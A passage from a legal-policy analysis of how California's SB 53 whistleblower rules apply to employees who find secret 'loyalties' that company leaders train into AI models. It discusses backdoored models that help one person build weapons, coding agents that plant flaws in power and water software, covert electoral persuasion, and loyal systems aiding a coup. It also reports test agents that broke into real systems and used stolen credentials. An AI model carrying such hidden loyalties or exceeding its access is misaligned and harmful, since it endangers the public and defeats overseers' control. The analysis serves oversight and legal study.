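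An ordinary employee can have "reasonable cause to believe" that the order was unauthorised without seeing the board's minutes. An instruction not to mention the work to any director, a false entry in the log, or a missing signature that the framework requires would be good evidence. She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has not reported the incident. Reports to the Office are confidential, so she may not be able to check, but a chief executive who has hidden the loyalty from the board is unlikely to have disclosed it to the state. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company that reports an incident has a reason to tell its staff, since this discourages them from going to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

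### Which of the people likely to know are covered

Whether a particular loyalty counts as an incident does not affect who is covered, because the definition depends only on whether the employee is "responsible" for dealing with the risk of incidents in general. A safety researcher remains a covered employee even if a court later decides the chief executive authorised everything.

It is unclear which employees count as "responsible". The Institute for Law & AI says that the word could cover a large share of an AI company's staff or only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* similarly describes covered employees as an "ambiguously defined subset". The following examples of four people who might discover a hidden loyalty show how the word's meaning affects who is protected.

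A model auditor on the company's own staff, whose job is to test whether models deceive their developer, is the clearest case of a covered employee, because that work directly assesses the risk of the fourth kind of incident. An auditor from an outside evaluation firm is in a much worse position, and the Institute says that evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation. SB 53 does not specify who must employ a covered employee. But it requires notices in the developer's own workplaces and refers to the developer "disciplining or terminating" covered employees, which suggests that the legislature had the developer's own staff in mind.

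**A security engineer** who protects the model's weights has a good claim to be covered. The Labor Code's version of the first kind of critical safety incident includes unauthorised access that leads to loss of property, and the Institute reasons that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for that risk. The main practical effect of this difference between the two codes is that security staff can more easily show they are covered. The difference does not oblige a company to report anything more.

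**A post-training engineer** adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training and is the person most likely to receive the order. An engineer whose job includes teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests manages the risk of critical safety incidents, but one whose job is to make the model better at writing code has a weaker claim to protection. A company policy that makes everyone on the training team responsible for spotting and reporting unsafe behaviour would strengthen that claim.

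An annual notice might also help an employee show that they are covered. SB 53 requires a developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices in the workplace or in writing every year. If a company has sent an engineer the written notice and obtained the acknowledgement the law requires, it will find it awkward to argue later that the engineer was never covered. It could reply that it sends the notice to everyone as a precaution.

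A contractor who labels the training examples may be the first to see the loyalty, but to be protected they would have to argue that they are an employee. California's Labor Code helps by presuming that a worker is an employee unless the business proves otherwise, though the presumption has many exceptions. The contractor would also have to show that they were responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which is difficult for somebody hired to label data.

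Leaders who want a loyal model can give the work to people with no safety duties, or to a contractor, and keep it away from the auditors. The people who know about the work would then be protected only for reporting violations, if they are protected at all, and in the early stages there may be no violation to report.

### Orders that nobody has carried out

Suppose that on Monday the chief executive writes to a post-training engineer who is a covered employee. The message says that starting next month, the team will retrain the coding model to plant weaknesses in power companies' software. On Tuesday, before anyone has prepared any data, the engineer tells the Attorney General.

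Because there has been no incident, and perhaps no violation, the engineer must rely on the danger category, which protects information that the developer's "activities pose a specific and substantial danger". The company would say that it has not done anything yet. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, and that risk must come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which does not include sending a message about plans for next month.

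The wording somewhat favors the company. The legislature's definition of a frontier developer refers to a person who has "initiated the training" of a model and to the computing power that the person "intends to use". The legislature evidently knew how to mention early stages and intentions, but it mentioned neither in the danger category.

On the other hand, "activities" is a broad word that could cover choosing a project, assigning a team to it and setting a date. Most software companies would say that a product's development begins well before anyone runs the code. The definition of catastrophic risk also concerns future harm, since it depends on whether the company's conduct "will materially contribute" to harm. And the rule of liberal construction favours a reading that lets an employee speak up before the harm occurs.

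Much depends on how far the plan has gone. If the chief executive only wondered aloud whether such a model was possible, no activity poses a danger. The engineer's position on Tuesday is arguable. Once a colleague starts writing the training examples, the company is developing the model, and the argument that nothing has happened is no longer convincing. The examples also make the danger more "specific and substantial", because they show what the model will do.

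In November 2025, the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, whether the law protected employees who raised concerns before any harm had occurred. Wiener answered, "I think it would be before or after," and added that before was better. Courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a bill after it has passed, but the law's text supports his answer for catastrophic dangers.

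The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect employees who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident, even through the company's internal channels. If the coding model's hidden flaws could burn two or three technicians but not cause a blackout, the danger is too small for the danger category, and the company has no incident to conceal until someone is hurt. If that happens and the retraining was unauthorised, the company must report it within 15 days. Unless the order also breaks the framework or some other law, the engineer cannot make a protected report until somebody has been hurt and the company has missed that deadline.

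## Loyalties capable of sabotage, cyberattack or weapons assistance

An employee who finds a hidden loyalty before it has hurt anyone will often have no incident to report, so protection often depends on the danger category. That category is most likely to cover loyalties that could kill people or destroy property on a large scale, such as a model that helps its principal make a weapon, a coding agent that plants flaws in critical software, or an agent that attacks the principal's rivals.

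### Weapons help for one person

In case 4, the model helps the principal make a weapon but refuses to help anyone else. This case fits the definition of catastrophic risk most easily, because the item on weapons covers "expert-level assistance" and has no condition about human oversight. The model's help counts even if the principal directs the whole project and checks every answer. The employee also doesn't need to argue that the model is evading anyone's control.

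The employee does need evidence that the help would be at an expert's level, but the company may already have that evidence. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safety training, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). If a developer's tests show that such a version can guide a user through making a nerve agent, a released model that drops its safeguards for the principal can probably do the same.

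A model with a hidden loyalty is harder to control than the models without safeguards that developers keep for testing, though the company's lawyer could argue that one more such model cannot be a catastrophic risk. A developer's safety staff know about the test models and can control who uses them. The hidden loyalty puts the same ability in every product built on the model, and perhaps three people know how to unlock it. If a password unlocks it, anyone who steals the password can get the same help.

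SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. Textbooks and journals describe many of the steps in making a chemical weapon, and the exclusion covers a model that only repeats them. An expert adviser can also, for example, work out why a particular batch failed, and that answer is unlikely to be in any textbook.

Foreseeability is the hardest element to prove, because few chief executives want to make a nerve agent. If the training examples teach the model to obey the principal on every subject, the company will say the chief executive just wanted an assistant that never refuses. That explanation is much less convincing if the examples include questions about growing pathogens.

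People other than the principal might also misuse the model. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals" to create bioweapons with AI products, so it is foreseeable that someone who obtained the password would try the same.

### Planted flaws and attacks on rivals

In case 3, a coding agent plants security flaws in software it writes for an electricity company. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", and the AI company's lawyer would say planting a flaw isn't one, because the customer gave the agent permission to write the code. On this view, the attack happens later, when somebody uses the flaw, and if the leaders do that by hand, the attacker is a human and not the agent.

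The ordinary usage of "cyberattack" favours the employee. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, reached its first victims through the servers of a Ukrainian software company they trusted as a supplier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) calls it a malware attack. A coding agent that plants a flaw abuses the same kind of trust.

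It also matters who uses the flaw. If a second agent finds and exploits it without supervision, models have carried out the whole attack. If the leaders exploit it a year later, the employee has to argue that the resulting blackout is still an incident "involving" the model's earlier work. The item on evading control would at least avoid the argument about what a cyberattack is. The electricity company never authorised the flaw and doesn't know about it, so the item could apply if a court accepts that it protects users.

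The company might also rely on the exclusion for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, since flawed code nearly always causes harm together with other programs. But the exclusion applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and without the planted flaw the attacker might have had no way in.

A coding agent with a hidden loyalty could affect a lot of software. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from 2024 and 2025 in which major technology companies said AI generated 25–30% of their new code. The share has grown since then.

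In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the corrupted agent adds so few flaws that its code looks no worse than other AI-written code. An employee would therefore do better to compare the code the agent writes for different customers. Finding four times as many security flaws in an electricity company's code as in a toy shop's would be much better evidence than any single bug.

An agent that attacks the principal's rivals is easier to classify, because breaking into a competitor's network is a cyberattack. If the agent picks its own targets while nobody is watching, it probably also meets the oversight condition. The harm requirement is harder to meet, because leaders would usually attack a rival to take its customers or lower its value, and little of that counts under SB 53.

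### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

Events in 2026 are strong evidence that agents can carry out such attacks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

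The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows the agents running commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own models until 20 July.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

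Other incidents followed. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

None of these incidents resulted from an ordered loyalty. OpenAI said its agents took actions "that no human directed". Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The company had told the models they had no internet access, and they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The incidents are evidence of what agents can do, but an agent with an ordered loyalty would also have a motive and a chosen victim.

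The company could answer that these models were running without the safeguards developers put on their public products. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. That answer is good for accidents, but weaker if the leaders who ordered the loyalty also decide what the safeguards block.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

Even the Hugging Face break-in fell far short of SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

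Suppose that a coding agent maintains software for hospitals and power companies. The outcomes below show how the thresholds work.

| Outcome | Is the harm large enough? |
|---|---|
| A planted flaw shuts down one hospital system and 60 patients die | Yes |
| The failure kills 30 patients and seriously injures 25 | Yes, because deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, making 55 |
| The failure kills exactly 50 patients | No, because the law requires more than 50 |
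| The failure kills 40 patients and destroys $900 million of equipment | No, because each figure falls short and the law does not combine them |
| Thirty separate failures kill two patients each | Probably not, although 60 patients die |
| One attack destroys $1.2 billion of power equipment | Yes |
| Twelve separate attacks each destroy $100 million of power equipment | Probably not, although the total is $1.2 billion |

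The repeated failures and attacks probably do not qualify because the harm must arise from "a single incident involving a foundation model doing" one of the three listed things. SB 53 does not define "incident", but the incident has to involve something the model does. The model sabotaged thirty pieces of work on separate occasions, so the thirty hospital failures should not count as one incident merely because they all result from one order from the chief executive or one training run.

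The answer would probably be different if the model put one flaw into an update for thirty hospitals and they all failed on the same night. For comparison, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024. People still speak of this as one outage, though *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* linked it to service disruptions at 759 US hospitals.

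AI companies also count related events as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, and OpenAI calls it one incident. Anthropic counted four separate test runs as a single incident when they hit the same organisation.

A court would not have to count incidents the way these companies do, but their practice suggests that a shared target or cause can matter more than the number of model copies involved. If so, a loyalty that activates everywhere on a set date will meet the single-incident requirement more easily than one that does slow damage for years, even if the slow damage kills more people.

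An employee's lawyer could argue that the deaths do not have to come from a single incident. In the definition, "arising from a single incident" directly follows the words about property, with no comma, and courts sometimes apply such a phrase only to the words nearest to it.

But the list of three kinds of conduct is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase did not apply to deaths, neither would the list, and a foreseeable risk of 51 deaths could count as catastrophic whatever the model was doing. A court is unlikely to accept that reading. The Institute for Law & AI also reads the single-incident limit as applying to deaths.

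### What counts as a billion dollars of property

The insurance firm Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. That is more than five times SB 53's threshold.

However, *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024) explains that the estimate covers lost revenue and increased expenses. Most of the losses came from interrupted business. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights, claimed $500 million. CrowdStrike's update did not destroy the computers, and a fix was public within 12 hours. If a model with a hidden loyalty caused an outage like this, the "damage to, or loss of, property" might be very small.

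NotPetya is a better candidate because it damaged the computers it infected. The U.S. Department of Justice put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion, and the White House estimated the worldwide total at $10 billion. But these figures also include lost business. Merck, a pharmaceutical company, at first attributed $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in additional costs to the attack, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*.

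Lost sales are hard to count as lost property, because a company does not own sales it has not made. The cost of restoring a wiped computer is easier to count as property damage, because the company owns the computer.

It is less clear whether damaged data and software count as damaged property. The transparency chapter defines property as "tangible or intangible," which should cover them, but the whistleblower chapter doesn't define the term. The company's lawyer would argue that the California Legislature knew how to include intangible property and chose not to in the whistleblower chapter.

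The employee can reply that the whistleblower chapter separately excludes "loss of value of equity". Shares are intangible property, so the exclusion would be unnecessary if the chapter covered only physical things. The legislature may have copied the exclusion from the other chapter as a precaution, but the employee's reading still seems better, especially since California courts read the Labor Code in employees' favour.

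Suppose a loyal agent attacks a rival manufacturer and newspapers put the loss at $1.2 billion. That figure consists of $400 million in ruined machinery, $250 million in destroyed data and software, $350 million in lost sales and a $200 million fall in the rival's market value.

The machinery counts, and the data and software bring the total to $650 million. Even if a court also counted the lost sales, the total would be exactly $1 billion, and the law requires more than that. The fall in market value never counts. An attack could ruin a competitor without coming close to the threshold.

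If victims discover planted flaws before anyone uses them, it may also be unclear whether the flaws caused any property damage or loss. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the government and companies have to rewrite years of software because they can no longer tell which code is safe. That could easily cost more than $1 billion. But the developer could argue that the code was already flawed when it was delivered, so its customers made a bad purchase and had no property damaged or lost.

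### Catastrophes that endanger nobody's health

A risk of more than $1 billion in property loss counts as a catastrophic risk. But an employee who can show that risk may still be unable to use the danger category, because it also requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

Suppose the leaders train an agent to steal from a rival's bank accounts, and it could take $1.2 billion in one night, unsupervised. The definition of catastrophic risk lists theft, and the stolen money counts as lost property. But if the rival makes video games, the theft endangers nobody's health or safety, so the employee would have to report a violation of law instead. For example, if the company had told the public that its models posed no such risk, the employee could report that as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

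The answer changes if the same attack also reaches a hospital. NotPetya hit Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, which lost its computer systems for cardiology, radiology, surgery and other functions for about a week. The Department of Justice called this "a threat to public health and safety", without mentioning any deaths.

This example suggests a way to meet both requirements. If a cyberattack could foreseeably destroy more than $1 billion of property, the property loss makes the risk catastrophic. The danger to patients must then be specific and substantial, but section 1107.1 does not require it to threaten more than 50 of them.

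The company could object that the danger must result from the catastrophic risk, and that patients are in danger because the hospital's computers fail, not because other companies lose money. But SB 53 defines the risk as one of harm from an incident, and the same incident would cause both the computer failure and the financial losses. An employee who finds a loyalty aimed at business software therefore has reason to check whether hospitals, water companies or emergency services use that software.

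### Judging a loyalty that has not acted

A hidden loyalty may do nothing for years, so the employee will often have to predict what it would do. SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material" and sets no minimum probability.

"Foreseeable" harm should include harm that is not imminent. Federal agencies drew this distinction in October 2026 in guidance on AI incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance treats an event as a near miss if it created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident, which suggests that a risk can be foreseeable without being imminent. The guidance does not govern SB 53, but the ordinary meaning of "foreseeable" is the same.

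"Material" excludes risks that are trivial or far-fetched. In securities law, courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both its likelihood and its size. If a California court did the same, a 2% chance that a planted flaw would black out a city in winter could be material, while a 2% chance of a brief outage at a single office would not be.

An employee also needs to connect what the model can do to the harm in the definition. Arnold and Llerena called the Hugging Face break-in "quite attenuated" from future events that might cause mass injury or damage. They were discussing the reporting of incidents, but a company could say the same about a dormant loyalty. The employee could narrow the gap with several kinds of evidence:

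- training examples that reward the model for damaging a particular kind of system
- tests in which the model did this successfully
- a list of customers who run such systems and are due to receive the model
- signs that the leaders have weakened the monitoring that might catch it

A small set of training examples can be reasonable cause for concern, even if the company says that so few could not have had much effect. In research by Anthropic, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A test of the finished model would be stronger evidence than the examples alone.

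The company's best objection may be that a loyalty that needs a password to activate is harmless until the principal decides to use it. The leaders' decision to pay for the training is some evidence that they expect to use it. But if they wanted the loyalty only as a last resort, the employee may struggle to show more than a remote possibility that it would be used.

The danger must also be "specific and substantial". The federal law that protects government employees who disclose dangers uses almost the same words, and courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. By that standard, it is too vague to say only that a model is loyal to the chief executive and might do anything.

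An employee would describe a specific danger by reporting that the model adds a flaw to the pump-control code of three named water companies, that the flaw lets an outsider change the chemical dose, and that the companies will install the code in March. If those companies supply 400,000 people, the danger is also plainly substantial.

An employee can meet this requirement more easily when reporting a narrow loyalty, because they can identify the trigger and the target. With a broad loyalty, the model chooses its own opportunities, so even the engineers who trained it may not know whom it will harm. The employee can then more easily argue that no human supervises the model's attacks, but will have more difficulty describing a specific danger.

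An employee could try to solve this by testing the model in realistic settings before reporting. If a broadly loyal agent repeatedly disables the safety systems at a simulated chemical plant owned by a rival, the employee can describe that danger, even though the model might behave differently after release.

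## Loyalties that influence elections or help leaders seize power

Company leaders might want a hidden loyalty that changes what people believe, how they vote or what a government does. Such a loyalty could do a country more harm than a blackout. But under SB 53, only deaths, serious injuries and property damage count toward catastrophic harm, so an employee who reports such a loyalty will often struggle to use the danger category. The category is easier to use for a planted flaw in pump-control code, because an engineer can describe how the flaw could hurt people.

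### Slanted answers

Grok 4's behaviour in July 2025 is the closest public example of case 1, in which a model slants its answers towards the chief executive's opinions. In the blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched the social network X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". But another user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine", and when Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long answer with a table of both sides' arguments.

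Willison found nothing about Musk in xAI's instructions to the model. He guessed that Grok had reasoned from information about who owned xAI. xAI similarly said that the model treated itself as having no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's views "to align itself with the company". According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also wrote in the model's revised instructions that this behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

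If the leaders of another company ordered the same behaviour, they would probably hide it better. Willison was able to watch Grok search for Musk's posts, but a company could train its chief executive's opinions into the model so that it expressed them without searching. A covered employee who found the training data might then have the only clear evidence.

The danger category almost certainly would not protect that employee's report. Its list of conduct covers slanted answers only if a court reads the item on evading control very broadly. Even then, a biased opinion about a foreign war would not foreseeably cause the deaths of more than 50 of the model's users. The company could also point out that the chief executive's opinions are already public, and SB 53 excludes risks from information available elsewhere in a similar form.

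The employee's case would be slightly stronger if the opinions were about medicine. A chief executive who distrusts a vaccine could have the model steer parents away from it, and children could die. But the deaths would follow from thousands of separate conversations over many months, so they would be hard to present as a single incident. Bad medical advice is also not on the list.

### How far chatbots move voters

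In case 2, the leaders secretly use a chatbot with millions of users to help a candidate win. Since 2024, researchers have run large studies that partly test whether this would work.

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in conversation. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes experiments that David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran during three national elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that promoted one of the candidates. Among more than 2,300 Americans in 2024, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

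In AFP's *Studies* (2025), Rand said roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the US effect remained after a month.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. A month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. Training a model specifically to persuade could make it up to 51% more persuasive, though the same methods made its claims less accurate. Company leaders control this kind of training and could order it along with a hidden loyalty.

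Chatbots can also persuade people more than campaign advertising does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points.

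Elections also depend on who votes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A chatbot loyal to a candidate might therefore achieve more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents.

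The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that those in the election studies knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. An AI with a hidden loyalty would have to influence people who came for help with unrelated tasks, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet.

The closest test of that situation found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they gave some participants, chosen at random, a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the subject came up naturally.

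Eight weeks with the hidden version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single open conversation about the policy at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden version by about one, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The hidden version had few chances to work because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy.

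Users also rated the hidden version as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it. That would hurt the business and make the loyalty less effective at influencing users, since DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

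A determined company might sway users more than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept its arguments brief and did not train it to persuade. But they chose a policy on which people change their minds fairly easily, and views of a presidential candidate would be harder to change. They also cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, though the total number of conversations is very large. Even a one-point shift could decide a close race, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were using AI for election information before the midterms.

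Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers over time, since the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. This should work for a chatbot that favours a candidate in every conversation, but it is less likely to catch one that does so only when an undecided voter in a marginal district asks, because auditors would need to guess the right voter and district. Lamerton and Roger's audits mostly missed a narrow loyalty to a politician.

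### Why a changed election result does not count

The size of a loyalty's effect on an election makes almost no difference under the danger category. If a loyal chatbot swayed every undecided voter in the country, it might change who takes office, but nobody would have died or lost property. Persuasion is also not one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

The employee would have the same problem if the AI changed the result by hacking. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a county's computers and alters the vote count. This is a cyberattack, so the conduct is on the list. But correcting the count might cost the county $3 million, far below the $1 billion threshold, and there would still be no danger to public health or safety.

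SB 53 requires the deaths to arise from an incident in which the model does something on the list. An employee's lawyer might argue that the harm comes later, because the candidate has promised to start a war or close hospitals. But a war that a president starts with the support of a congress two years after the election is too far removed from a chatbot's advice to voters.

The employee may be able to rely on other laws. Federal law bars corporations from contributing to candidates for federal office, and if the leaders and the campaign arranged for the chatbot to help the candidate, that help might count as a contribution. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reasonably believes that this is a violation and reports it to a government agency. The argument that the help was a contribution is weaker if the leaders acted without telling the campaign. A false public claim that the chatbot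 is neutral might also break consumer-protection law.

Telling voters about the loyalty would probably be the quickest way to weaken its influence, because people resist a chatbot they think is biased. But SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells a journalist, and the Attorney General could receive a report three weeks before the election and still be reviewing it when the winner takes office.

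### Violence, extortion and fraud for a candidate

Some election loyalties would involve crimes, and a few of these might fall within the danger category.

The loyalty most likely to qualify is one that makes a model incite mass violence. For example, leaders could train a chatbot to tell a losing politician's angriest supporters to bring weapons and storm a building where officials are counting votes. The attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which would meet the harm threshold and clearly endanger public safety.

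The list of crimes includes murder and assault but not incitement. In California, however, a person who intentionally encourages a murder can be guilty of the murder itself, so the employee could argue that the model's messages would amount to murder if a human had sent them. The company would reply that the legislature meant only models that kill people themselves, and that a model has no intentions in the legal sense. The first reply is weak if courts apply the ordinary rules on who is guilty of a murder. The second is too broad, because it would mean that no model could ever meet a definition based on what the conduct would be "if committed by a human".

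The employee would find it harder to show that the violence was foreseeable. The petition experiments suggest that chatbots can move sympathetic people to act, but signing a petition takes almost no effort, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to actions with higher stakes. The employee would need evidence such as training examples that reward the model for naming a target and a time. This argument could succeed on the right facts, but it covers only leaders willing to have people killed, and most leaders who want to swing an election would choose a quieter method.

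Extortion matches the listed conduct much more closely, but it is much less likely to meet the harm threshold. A model could read an election official's private messages, find evidence of an affair and threaten to reveal it unless the official rejects several thousand ballots. California's definition of extortion includes using fear to obtain an official act from a public officer, so the model's conduct would qualify if nobody supervised it. But the threat would only frighten the official and falsify the count. The danger category would apply only if the official act itself endangered many people, for instance if the model forced a police chief to withdraw officers from a counting centre that an armed crowd was about to attack.

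Theft by false pretense is the weakest of these arguments, because a vote is not property. The chatbot in case 2 might not even lie, since arguments built on accurate claims can, in Rand's words, "mislead by omission". A donation is property, so a chatbot that lied to raise money for the candidate could commit the crime. But if each donor gave $50, it would have to deceive more than 20 million of them to pass $1 billion, and the company would say that each donation was a separate incident. In the first petition experiment, the chatbots persuaded people to give an average of eight pence more. Either way, nobody's health or safety would be at risk.

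### How secretly loyal systems could help leaders seize power

In case 5, the leaders want power itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the main argument for taking this seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought.

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can resign and workers can strike. If AI systems replace enough of these people, a leader no longer needs their consent. In most countries a leader could not openly demand that the army's robots obey only one person, so a secret loyalty would be useful. Robots with one would pass the military's security tests and behave lawfully until the day of the coup.

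A company's chief executive could start this process years earlier. In the scenario that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty to the one it helps build, until loyal models are designing military systems. The coup would need to control only part of the army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could stop other forces from intervening.

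*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, covers more ordinary government work. It points out that staff in every branch of the US government use the same few models to research policy, summarise bills and draft memos. A model that always puts one option first could influence thousands of decisions without making a detectable error. In national security, a loyal model could be "blind" to intelligence that incriminates the person it serves.

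The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries mainly about who checks AI models for hidden loyalties. The federal bodies able to test the models belong to the executive branch, which also buys them, controls exports of AI chips and enforces antitrust law. Its officials have good reason to look for a loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not for a loyalty to themselves. A company's leaders might add such a loyalty without an explicit request, because heavily regulated companies learn to anticipate what their regulators want. The think tank therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

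This conflict of interest also affects an employee's choice of whom to tell. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", but if the leaders built the loyalty to please a senior federal official, most of the obvious authorities work for that official's administration. California's Attorney General would usually be the safer choice, but may pass the report to the federal government after "strongly" considering risks to national security, among other things. The statute does not require anyone to consider whether the report accuses the official who will receive it.

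### Takeovers with and without bloodshed

SB 53 does not mention coups, so the employee's protection depends on what the loyal system would do to help carry one out. In all the examples below, the system is loyal to the AI company's leaders.

| What the loyal system does | Is the harm large enough? | Is the conduct on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones attack troops guarding the parliament and kill 200 | Yes | Yes, as murder if nobody supervises the attack, and probably as evading the control of the armed forces |
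| An intelligence model hides a warning of a bombing because the evidence would also incriminate the leaders, and 300 people die | Yes, if the warning would probably have prevented the deaths | Probably, as evading the control of the intelligence agency |
| Drones ignore an order to defend the capital, and the government surrenders without a shot | Not from the surrender itself | Probably, as evading the control of the armed forces |
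| A model that screens officers for promotion favours the leaders' allies for three years | No | Doubtful, because officials still approve each promotion |

A report of the first example would be about as strong as a report of a hidden loyalty can be. If the chief executive personally chose each target, the item on crimes would probably not cover the attack, because a human supervised it. The item on evading control would still apply if the armed forces count as the "user" and if evading either the developer or the user is enough. Even on a cautious reading, a drone that ignores its commander has evaded its user's control.

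The company might still have a technical defence, because the danger must involve a foundation model and a small program that only steers a drone is too specialised to be one. The employee would need to show that a general model was sending commands to that program, or that the company had adapted a general model to fly the drone.

The bloodless takeover is a harder case. The conduct probably qualifies, but the immediate result is a new government and no deaths. An employee's lawyer could argue that the treasury and the military bases are lost property worth far more than $1 billion. A court might accept that property taken by force is "lost", or it might decide that the state still owns it and only the government has changed. Winning that argument would satisfy only the harm threshold, and the employee would still have to show a danger to public health or safety.

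The better argument is that a coup is rarely safe, whatever its leaders intend. When a government surrenders without a fight, it is usually because it believes the other side can kill its defenders. If the plan relies on armed drones, some commander may decide to resist. The definition requires only a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths, so an employee with evidence of such a plan would not have to prove that anyone would fire. This argument does not help much if the leaders rely on promotions, delayed orders and slanted briefings, since such a takeover might be over before anyone knew to resist.

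The employee could also point to what the leaders might do after a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a ruler who no longer depends on other people could commit atrocities. That is a serious reason to fear a coup, but a massacre five years later would normally be a separate incident. The danger category would cover the massacre only if the employee could show that a model would foreseeably take part.

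### Lawful federal activity and federal contracts

Two provisions of SB 53 limit its effect on models used by the federal government. The first excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. Without this exclusion, a military model that worked as intended and helped to kill more than 50 enemy soldiers in a war might pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

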